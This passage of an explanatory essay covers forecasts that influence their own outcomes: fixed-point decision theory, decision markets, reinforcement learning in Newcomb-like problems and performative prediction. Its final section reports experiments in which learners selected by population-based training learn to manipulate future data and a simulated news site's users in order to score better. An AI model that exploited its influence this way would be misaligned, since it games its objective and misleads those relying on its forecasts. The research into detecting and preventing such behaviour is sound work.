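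Kosoy's agent succeeds because its two hypotheses disagree at the fixed points it adopts. In the bank example, the false hypothesis agreed with the truth at exactly the prediction the newspaper settled on, and a similar hypothesis would stop her agent from learning. Suppose the agent knows that B is the coin, but gives half its weight to a false hypothesis that A is on with only half the probability the agent expects. Its only fixed point is then certainty that A will stay off, where the true and false hypotheses agree. Kosoy's example therefore shows that an agent can learn what it controls, but only if its false hypotheses differ from the truth at the fixed points it adopts.

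### Would exploring help?

A commenter thought Demski was asking too much. The commenter's example was that doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes might instantly bring about utopia. Nobody will find out, and nobody holds this against a theory of learning. Demski accepted the comparison and said the difficulties count against FixDT only in the sense that one would be happier without them. This seems too generous to the theory, because nobody has any reason to expect much from the handstand, while the newspaper in the trap is 84% sure of the hypothesis under which 0.1 is both accurate and far better.

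The commenter also argued that the agent could explore. Demski replied that exploring can't confirm a fixed point the agent didn't already believe in unless the agent also tries beliefs that aren't fixed points, which violates the epistemic constraint. The commenter answered that evidence from one belief can still change the agent's opinion of another. This evidence can reveal even a repulsive fixed point. If the newspaper prints 0.5, runs occur 47.6% of the time, and if it prints 0.7, they occur 71.8% of the time. Runs are less frequent than predicted in the first case and more frequent in the second, so a continuous f must have a fixed point in between. The newspaper can narrow the range by trying numbers inside it.

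This would work, but slowly. The newspaper would need about 1,700 banks to distinguish a rate of 47.6% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence. Most of the numbers it tried would also be wrong, and it would know this when it printed them, unless its map at the time showed that they would come true once printed.

Their other disagreement concerned what happens once the agent reaches a repulsive fixed point. Demski argued that a trader who holds the market at such a point must locate it exactly and makes no reliable profit, so will eventually go broke. Near an attractive fixed point, a trader can profit from a rough guess. The commenter thought that traders who believe in the fixed point should profit at the expense of those who don't, and Demski suggested trying to prove it. The commenter answered that a hypothesis inconsistent with the fixed point makes a false prediction there and so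 loses weight, but hesitated to call such a simple argument a proof.

### Bets that nobody has to settle

Demski divides the obstacle into two parts. A true hypothesis gets no credit for making a good fixed point available, and a false one is not penalized for ruling it out. The second part also affects ordinary choices between acts, and economists have studied it in decision markets.

Robin Hanson proposed these markets as a way to choose between options by letting people bet on the consequences of each. Suppose a central bank will either guarantee deposits or wait. Traders forecast the risk of a run if it guarantees deposits in one market, and the risk if it waits in another. The central bank picks the option with the lower forecast risk and cancels all bets on the other one. A rich trader who dislikes guarantees can bet heavily that a guarantee would lead to a run. This raises the forecast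 risk for the guarantee, so the central bank waits. The bet is cancelled without being tested, and the trader gets all the money back. Demski reports that researchers call this the futarchy hack, after Hanson's name for government by such markets.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that a trader may have reason to lie even if she doesn't care what the central bank does. Suppose the forecasts are 20% for the guarantee and 40% for waiting, and a trader knows that the first is correct but the second should be 22%. The market uses the quadratic score to pay her for improving a forecast. If she corrects the second forecast to 22%, the central bank still chooses the guarantee, so her correction earns nothing. If she changes it to 19%, the central bank waits, which is the riskier option, and she earns 0.063 on average because 19% is much closer to the truth than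 40% was.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe a remedy in which the decision maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the payment for each bet by the probability of choosing the option it concerns. For example, the central bank might choose the option with the lower forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest correction to 22% pays out in only 1% of cases, but it pays a hundred times as much, so it earns 0.0648 on average, slightly more than the lie. Traders don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

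The central bank must use a random draw that sometimes selects an action the market considers worse, and it must then carry out that action. This is exploration again, with payments adjusted to offset how rarely some actions are tried.

### Agents that test large promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, look for a standard of rational learning that doesn't require an agent to randomize or refer to the rewards it would have received from options it didn't choose. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then sees the actual reward. A hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for every decision. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if its promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate.

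A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, it does not overestimate, which means that in the long run its average estimate is no higher than its average reward. Second, it covers every hypothesis in some large class. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis by doing what it recommended, and the record of those tests,

Σ (reward received − reward promised),

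must sink towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. In short, the agent may keep turning down a large promise only if the promise keeps failing.

Suppose an agent always takes the $5, which counts as a reward of 0.5, and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Every test gives a reward of exactly 1, as predicted, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to reject it. From some point on, the agent's estimate must then be 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take the $10 almost every time.

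Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's main result is that such agents exist and are computable. If every hypothesis in the class runs within a certain time limit, there is an agent that covers them all and takes only slightly longer. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no agent within the same limit can cover them all. Their agent holds an auction in each round, in which every hypothesis bids its promise, or as much of it as it can afford. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid, and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. All hypotheses receive small allowances that add up to an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has run out of money eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, which prevents the agent from overestimating in the long run.

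The rich trader's trick fails in this auction because a hypothesis can't bet that an option would turn out badly. It can only outbid the hypothesis that recommends that option, and then its own recommendation has to turn out as well as promised.

A boundedly rational inductive agent also handles problems where reasoning about rejected options leads to contradiction. In one example, option A gives a reward of ½, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew the value of both options and took the better one would contradict itself, because B is better exactly when the agent doesn't take it. The inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because A always gives the ½ promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, while B gives 0 whenever the agent tries it.

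More generally, if one option guarantees at least a certain reward and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. So the agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as long as the predictor foresees what it will do in each round, including rounds when it is only testing an option. If the predictor instead relies on the agent's past record, the opaque box will be empty when the agent first tests one-boxing, and the agent may reject one-boxing while still meeting the criterion. The criterion covers only the reward in the current round, so it leaves out the later benefit of a better reputation.

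The agent would escape the newspaper's trap, but it would not forecast honestly. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 whenever there is no run. While it prints 0.9, its average reward is 0.1. If a hypothesis recommends printing 0.1 and promises 0.9, the agent will test it and get the promised reward on average. But another hypothesis can recommend printing 0 and accurately promise 0.919, so the agent will end up printing numbers close to zero, even though the chance of a run is still 0.081 when it prints 0. Demski calls this approach perhaps the best remedy for untested bets, but had no proposal for combining it with FixDT. The combination would have to restore the requirement that forecasts be accurate.

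The theory does not determine what happens when two such agents play each other. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that, for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves by a fixed choice, some pair of these agents will converge to play arbitrarily close to that pattern. Two of them can therefore learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each considers only its present reward. Other pairs learn to defect, and the theorem does not show that cooperation is likely.

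### Learning when the world responds to the policy

Someone testing a self-driving car might let it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so careful driving will probably do better in the test. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people will learn that they can cut in front of these cars. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) opens with this example and cites reports of people bullying timid cars. The experiment correctly measures the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of always driving carefully, which is what the company needs to know.

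Bell and colleagues study a common kind of learning program in environments that respond to its policy. The program estimates the reward that each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally explores the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the program takes only the opaque box, and fills that box with probability p. When full, the opaque box holds 10, and taking both boxes always adds 5. Taking only the opaque box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5.

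Suppose the program starts by taking one box 95% of the time. It finds that taking one box earns 9.5 and taking both earns 14.5, so it takes both more often. As it does, both estimates fall, but the gap between them remains 5. The program ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 per round, although always taking one box would have earned it 10. All its estimates are accurate, but it never discovers that it lowered them itself, because it only compares actions under its present policy.

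The general theorem uses Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program settles on a policy, every action it still takes must be the best one given that policy. The proof assumes that the program's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops taking actions that look worse. If it were still taking a worse action, it would find a better one from its estimates and move away from the policy. Always taking one box fails this test, so the program cannot settle on it. A learner that averages its rewards, with no built-in theory of causes, thus behaves like a causal decision theorist.

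The choice a program learns to make depends heavily on how the predictor works. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified learning programs learn to take one box, the choice with the highest expected utility. Like AIXI, these programs can discover this by varying their choices, because their predictor foresees every action, including exploratory ones, with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, since others may know the probabilities with which a program chooses without being able to foresee its random draws.

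Several policies can be ratifiable at once, and the program may settle on a bad one. In another of their examples, the program plays a game with an opponent that uses the same policy. Both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the program chooses a with probability q, then a is worth 2q on average and b is worth 1 − q, so b looks better whenever q is below 1/3. A program that starts there will drift to always choosing b. When it explores a, the opponent is nearly always choosing b, so the program usually gets nothing and continues to favor b. The program's policy moves away from the mixture at 1/3 and toward one of the two pure policies, just as the newspaper's forecasts move away from 0.6 and toward 0.1 or 0.9.

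In other cases the program never settles. If the world's response is continuous, a ratifiable policy always exists, but in Death in Damascus that policy is to go to each city half the time. A program that always favours one action, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, can't adopt this policy, though one that randomizes more smoothly often can. When programs of the smoother kind reduced their randomness slowly enough in a variant where dying in Aleppo is only half as bad, they reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, which is also the best policy. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is repulsive, and proved that such a program almost surely never converges. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, the programs kept switching between the three moves in ever longer cycles.

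One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues note earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected utility among those they consider. They also suggest that a program might learn to predict its reward from a description of its policy, but leave open how practical this would be. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, gives a related reason for the agent to consider itself: if an environment bases its responses on simulations of the agent, performing well usually requires attention to what the agent would do. The practical difficulty is that testing policies takes time. To learn how readers respond to a more cautious newspaper, the editor would have to keep the new policy until readers noticed it, then repeat this for each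 alternative.

### Being right about everything one observes

Economists call the condition in which these agents get stuck a self-confirming equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined it in 1993 as one in which all players do what is best given their beliefs, and their beliefs are correct about everything that their own play allows them to observe. They may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's expectations about the others' strategies are fully correct. The newspaper that prints 0.9 because of the false hypothesis h is in much the same position as a player in a self-confirming equilibrium, since it is right about how often runs occur but wrong about its own part in them.

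Thomas Sargent used the idea in 1999 to study American inflation. In a simplified version of his model, a central bank tries to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. Unemployment is actually 5% minus any inflation the public did not expect. The public knows what the bank is aiming for, so only random errors in carrying out the policy come as a surprise.

Suppose the central bank aims for 5% inflation. Unemployment then averages 5%, but it is 4% when inflation happens to be 6%, and 6% when inflation happens to be 4%. The bank concludes from these data that unemployment equals 10% minus inflation. If that were true at every level of inflation, the best target would be 5%, because (10 − π)² + π² is lowest when inflation, π, is 5. So the bank keeps its target, and the data continue to fit its equation. It believes that ending inflation would raise unemployment to 10%.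 In fact, the public would come to expect no inflation, and unemployment would remain at 5%.

The random errors give the central bank an ideal experiment for measuring the effect of one month of unexpected inflation. But they don't show the effect of a lasting change of target, because the public would adjust to it. Likewise, the self-driving car that is careful on random days doesn't learn what would happen if it were always careful and people adjusted to that.

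In Sargent's model, a central bank that gives more weight to recent data can escape high inflation by accident. An unusual series of shocks makes the link between inflation and unemployment look weaker than it is, so the central bank lowers its inflation target a little. The public's expectations fall too, and the central bank sees inflation fall with hardly any rise in unemployment. It then believes in the link even less, and inflation drops quickly to nearly zero. After that, ordinary shocks gradually make the link visible again, and inflation creeps back up.

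## What happens when predictors are trained on outcomes they influence

Sargent's central bank keeps refitting its equation to data that its own policy has shaped. Engineers do much the same when they retrain a predictive model on recent outcomes, usually without asking whether the model influenced them. For example, if a lender's model predicts a high risk of default for an applicant, the lender charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the default goes into the records as evidence that the forecast was right.

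### Stable and optimal models

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this situation performative prediction in 2020. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters. The "distribution map" D plays the same role for a whole model as f does for the newspaper's single forecast.

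As with single forecasts, a performatively stable model is the best model for the data it brings about, while a performatively optimal model is the best when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, but the same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are risky and half are safe. If the lender forecast a 50% risk for everyone, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones would default. Interest rates follow the forecasts, so raising or lowering a group's forecast by one percentage point raises or lowers its true default rate by a fifth of a point.

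A model fitted to records from before the lender used such forecasts gives risky applicants a 70% chance of default. Once the lender uses it, 74% of them default. Retraining raises the forecast to 74% and the default rate to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, both converge to 75%, where the model is stable because retraining no longer changes it. The optimal model forecasts 83.3%, and 76.7% of risky applicants then default. It overestimates the default rate, but its average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, because the higher forecast makes defaults easier to predict.

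The lender can find the stable model without knowing that it has any influence, by retraining on the latest outcomes until the model stops changing. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is harder to establish, because the lender has to compare models that would each produce different data. It therefore has to know or estimate how applicants would respond to models it isn't using.

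### When retraining settles

For the newspaper, retraining means printing the share of banks that suffered a run after its last forecast. As before, repeated retraining moves a forecast of 0.5 down to 0.1 and a forecast of 0.7 up to 0.9. The first is within one percentage point of 0.1 by the eleventh retraining, and the second is within one percentage point of 0.9 by the twelfth. These figures assume that the newspaper covers enough banks between retrainings to measure the rate exactly. With only 100 banks each time, chance can push a forecast near 0.6 to the other side. After a forecast of 0.62, there is about a 27% chance that fewer than 60 of the 100 banks suffer a run, which puts the next forecast below 0.6.

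Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate the standard condition under which retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point:

εβ/γ < 1.

- **ε** limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models differ by some distance, the data they bring about differ by at most ε times that distance. (The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.)
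- **β** limits how much a change in the data can alter the gradient that training follows.
- **γ** is the smallest curvature of the error as a function of the parameters. A high γ means that the error grows quickly as the parameters move away from their best values.

Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which shifts the gradient by at most εβ. Since the error curves by at least γ, the best parameters move by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio.

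For a newspaper that minimizes squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f, about 1.245. The condition therefore fails. It had to fail, because it guarantees a single stable forecast and the bank has three. Retraining still converges, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. If readers are less responsive and the risk is 0.3 + 0.5p, the ratio εβ/γ is 0.5 and the condition holds. Forecasts that start at 0.2 then move to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, and converge to 0.6.

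Retraining may never settle if people react strongly against the forecast. Suppose the central bank overreacts, so that the risk is 1.1 − 1.2p for any forecast p between 0.1 and 0.9. The only accurate forecast is still 0.5, but a newspaper that starts at 0.6 moves further from it each time it retrains, to 0.38, then 0.644, then 0.327.

Retraining can settle on a poor model. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work showing that stable models can have the highest error of any model once their influence on outcomes is counted. This happens with the very trusting readers who make the risk 0.05 + 0.9p. The ratio is 0.9, so retraining always leads to the only honest forecast, 50%. That forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.5, the lowest of any forecast, while announcing 0% or 100% would score 0.9. The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal models are close together under similar conditions,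 but with influence this strong they are 50 percentage points apart.

### Stability whatever the response

Most earlier guarantees required influence to be weak and gradual. Real responses are often abrupt, as when schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Even for gradual responses, researchers showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once the ratio exceeds 1.

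Farina and Perdomo avoid these difficulties by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They use online algorithms, which update a model after each outcome, and require them to have "no regret". An algorithm has no regret if, in the long run, its average error is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever outcomes occur. Suitable versions of gradient training and of retraining on all past data have this property. If the forecaster draws at random from the models that such an algorithm produced over T rounds, the mixture is stable to within the total regret divided by T.

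The proof needs no assumption about how people respond because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent. The outcomes that occur differ by chance from those the models would produce on average, but the expected difference is zero. For a newspaper that minimizes squared error by retraining on its whole record, the mixture's expected error after T banks exceeds that of the best fixed forecast by at most (ln T + 1)/T, or about 0.008 after 1,000 banks.

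The example of regulators who guarantee deposits once the forecast reaches 0.5 illustrates what the theorem adds. A newspaper that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates forever between forecasting that a run is certain and forecasting no run. If it starts at 0.5 and then prints the average of all past outcomes, its next forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and the lower numbers keep rising towards 0.5. Without deliberately randomizing, it comes close to Perdomo's coin toss between 0.5 and a number just below it.

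Stability in this sense is a weaker condition than honesty. Suppose the newspaper with the original readers tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to announce a 100% or a 0% chance of a run. Runs follow 94.6% of the time after the first announcement and 8.1% of the time after the second, so the newspaper's average squared error is about 0.068. No single number printed every evening would have had an error much below 0.25 on the same outcomes. The mixture is therefore stable, although neither announcement is a fixed point of f.

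The theorem also doesn't determine where the newspaper's forecasts end up. A newspaper that starts at 50% and then prints the average of all past outcomes will announce either 0% or 100% for the second bank. If the first bank suffered a run, the second suffers one with 94.6% probability, and the forecasts will most likely end up near 90%.

The result extends to several forecasters who influence the same people. Earlier guarantees required the sum of the forecasters' squared ratios to be below 1, so they did not cover four or more newspapers with a ratio of 0.5 each. Farina and Perdomo assume only that each newspaper uses a no-regret algorithm. They also prove a similar result for readers who respond to the entire history of forecasts.

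### Telling influence from outside change

A forecaster's data can also change for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return. Its records change both because the population ages and because doctors give extra care to patients with high predicted risks.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe such a mixture as

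Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here D(θ) is the response to the model, Pₜ is the part of the data that the model doesn't affect, and αₜ is that part's share at time t. The condition for retraining becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, where α is the smallest share that occurs, so outside data dampen the feedback. For the newspaper, a share of about 20% is enough.

Suppose 30% of banks have customers who never see the newspaper, and 10% of those banks suffer runs. If the newspaper can't tell which banks they are and prints the same number for all, the only stable forecast is 10%. A newspaper that starts at 90% then prints 66%, 50%, 36% and 25%, because the low rate of runs at the unaffected banks moves its forecasts away from the bad equilibrium. If 90% of the unaffected banks suffered runs, the only stable forecast would be 90%, and even a newspaper that started at 10% would end up there.

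If outside conditions keep changing, the stable model moves and retraining lags behind it. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper bound on the total loss from this lag, which grows with the distance the stable model travels. They checked this in a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people, some of whom changed their features to improve their scores. Retraining did better with a quickly shrinking share for the outside part when that part changed at random each round, but with a large share when it stayed fixed. Because Lee and Zrnic programmed how people would respond, the simulation illustrates their theorem but isn't evidence of how strongly real borrowers react.

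Retraining works without separating the predictor's influence from outside changes, so it doesn't show which one affected the data. If a newspaper raises its forecast of a bank run from 10% to 15% and bank runs become more frequent, the cause could be the forecast or a recession.

Lee and Zrnic's method for approaching optimal models offers a way to tell whether a forecast influences the outcome. It randomly divides the population in two, deploys a slightly different model in each half, and adjusts the parameters towards the model with the lower error. The newspaper could print 8% in one half of its copies and 12% in the other. Both groups of readers face the same recession, so comparing them cancels Pₜ and leaves the effect of the forecast. Lee and Zrnic use the comparison to reduce error and don't present it as a test of influence. The two groups also must not affect each other, which is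 hard to ensure if they have accounts at the same bank.

This method takes more resources than retraining and is guaranteed to work in fewer cases. The guarantee requires the error, including the effect of the model's influence, to be a convex function of the parameters. Lee and Zrnic show that, under a further assumption about the response, the error is convex if the influence is at most half as strong as the condition for retraining allows. With the very trusting readers, the error is concave, so a newspaper that used the method would move away from 50% until it announced either 0% or 100%.

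### Changing people and learning about them

Forecasters usually train a model on a sample and then use it on a larger population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how wrong the model can be when people in both groups react to its forecasts. In the worst case, the forecasts come true in the sample, but people in the larger population act against them. For example, drivers who test a routing app in San Francisco might trust it completely and behave as it predicts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

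Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error. A large part of each limit depends on the share of people in the sample whose data change after the forecasts. If responses are strong enough, this part also grows exponentially with the number of retrainings.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records. Job centres try to predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to people at high risk, which makes the forecasts less accurate if the training works. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded characteristic that had changed two weeks later. The researchers calculate with 95% confidence that the model's error on the original population exceeds its error on the changed sample by at most 0.30 in logarithmic loss. The 3% of people who changed account for 0.29 of this bound, and random sampling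 accounts for 0.01.

The limit is loose, since forecasting 50% for everyone would give a logarithmic loss of 0.69. It is also only an upper bound on the error, not a measurement. The example doesn't establish that forecasts caused the changes, since that would require historical records of the forecasts, which Rodemann and colleagues note are usually unavailable.

Rodemann and colleagues then simulated a programme that trained between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 people, starting with those at highest predicted risk. They assumed that everyone who received training found work. The limit on the error rose as the programme trained more people. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

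The newspaper needs to vary its forecasts to learn whether they affect what people do. A job centre that trains many people likewise learns how they respond to training, but it learns less about who would have found work without it. Rodemann and colleagues therefore advise keeping the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using later samples to estimate how many people react. For the German sample, their formula puts that share at no more than about 3.1% of the population, if the population reacts as the sample did.

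The first model has the best guarantee, but it isn't necessarily the most accurate. The lender's first model predicted a 70% default rate for risky applicants, but 74% of them defaulted, and retraining corrected the error.

### Learners that exploit influence unasked

A learner might also start using its influence even though nobody intended it to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) devised what they describe as the first published tests for this. They call an incentive hidden if changing the data would improve the learner's performance but the learner wouldn't learn to do so, even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the goal stays the same.

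In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that round's expected error but removes the next round's error of 1 on the first number, so doing this every round brings the total to about 1.25 per round.

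Ordinary gradient training passed the test. Its corrections depend only on the current error, so they pull the prediction back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. With this added, they found high levels of failure. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier task in the next round, so it scored better and was more likely to be copied.

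The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating now improves its reward in the next round, but its designers want it to consider only the present reward, so it should always defect. Agents trained with basic learning methods did defect, but those trained with population-based training or Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes cooperated with their future selves.

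Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations affect what users like and which users stay. They built these effects into the simulation, so any method would cause some change. Population-based training made users' interests change earlier, faster and further, and it changed the user base more for the same level of accuracy.

These experiments are small and artificial. The learner in the first test consists of two adjustable numbers, and none of the tests involves real users or a language model. The experiments show that selecting among learners can be enough to produce the behaviour, but they don't measure how often it happens in deployed systems.

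In general, population-based training compares learners by their scores on outcomes they helped to bring about, and finding an optimal model requires this comparison. Suppose a publisher owns ten local newspapers, each covering its own banks, and every year replaces the two lowest-scoring papers with copies of the two highest-scoring. Since predicting a bank run with certainty scores higher than an honest forecast, papers that do so will tend to spread, although none of them has estimated how its forecasts affect outcomes.

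As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that makes the next round easier then benefits another learner instead of itself. This worked in both simple tests but not on the simulated news site. It also wouldn't help the publisher. If each editor moved to a new town every evening, they couldn't benefit tomorrow from what they print today, but today's forecast would still affect today's run, and forecasting a run with certainty would still earn the highest score.
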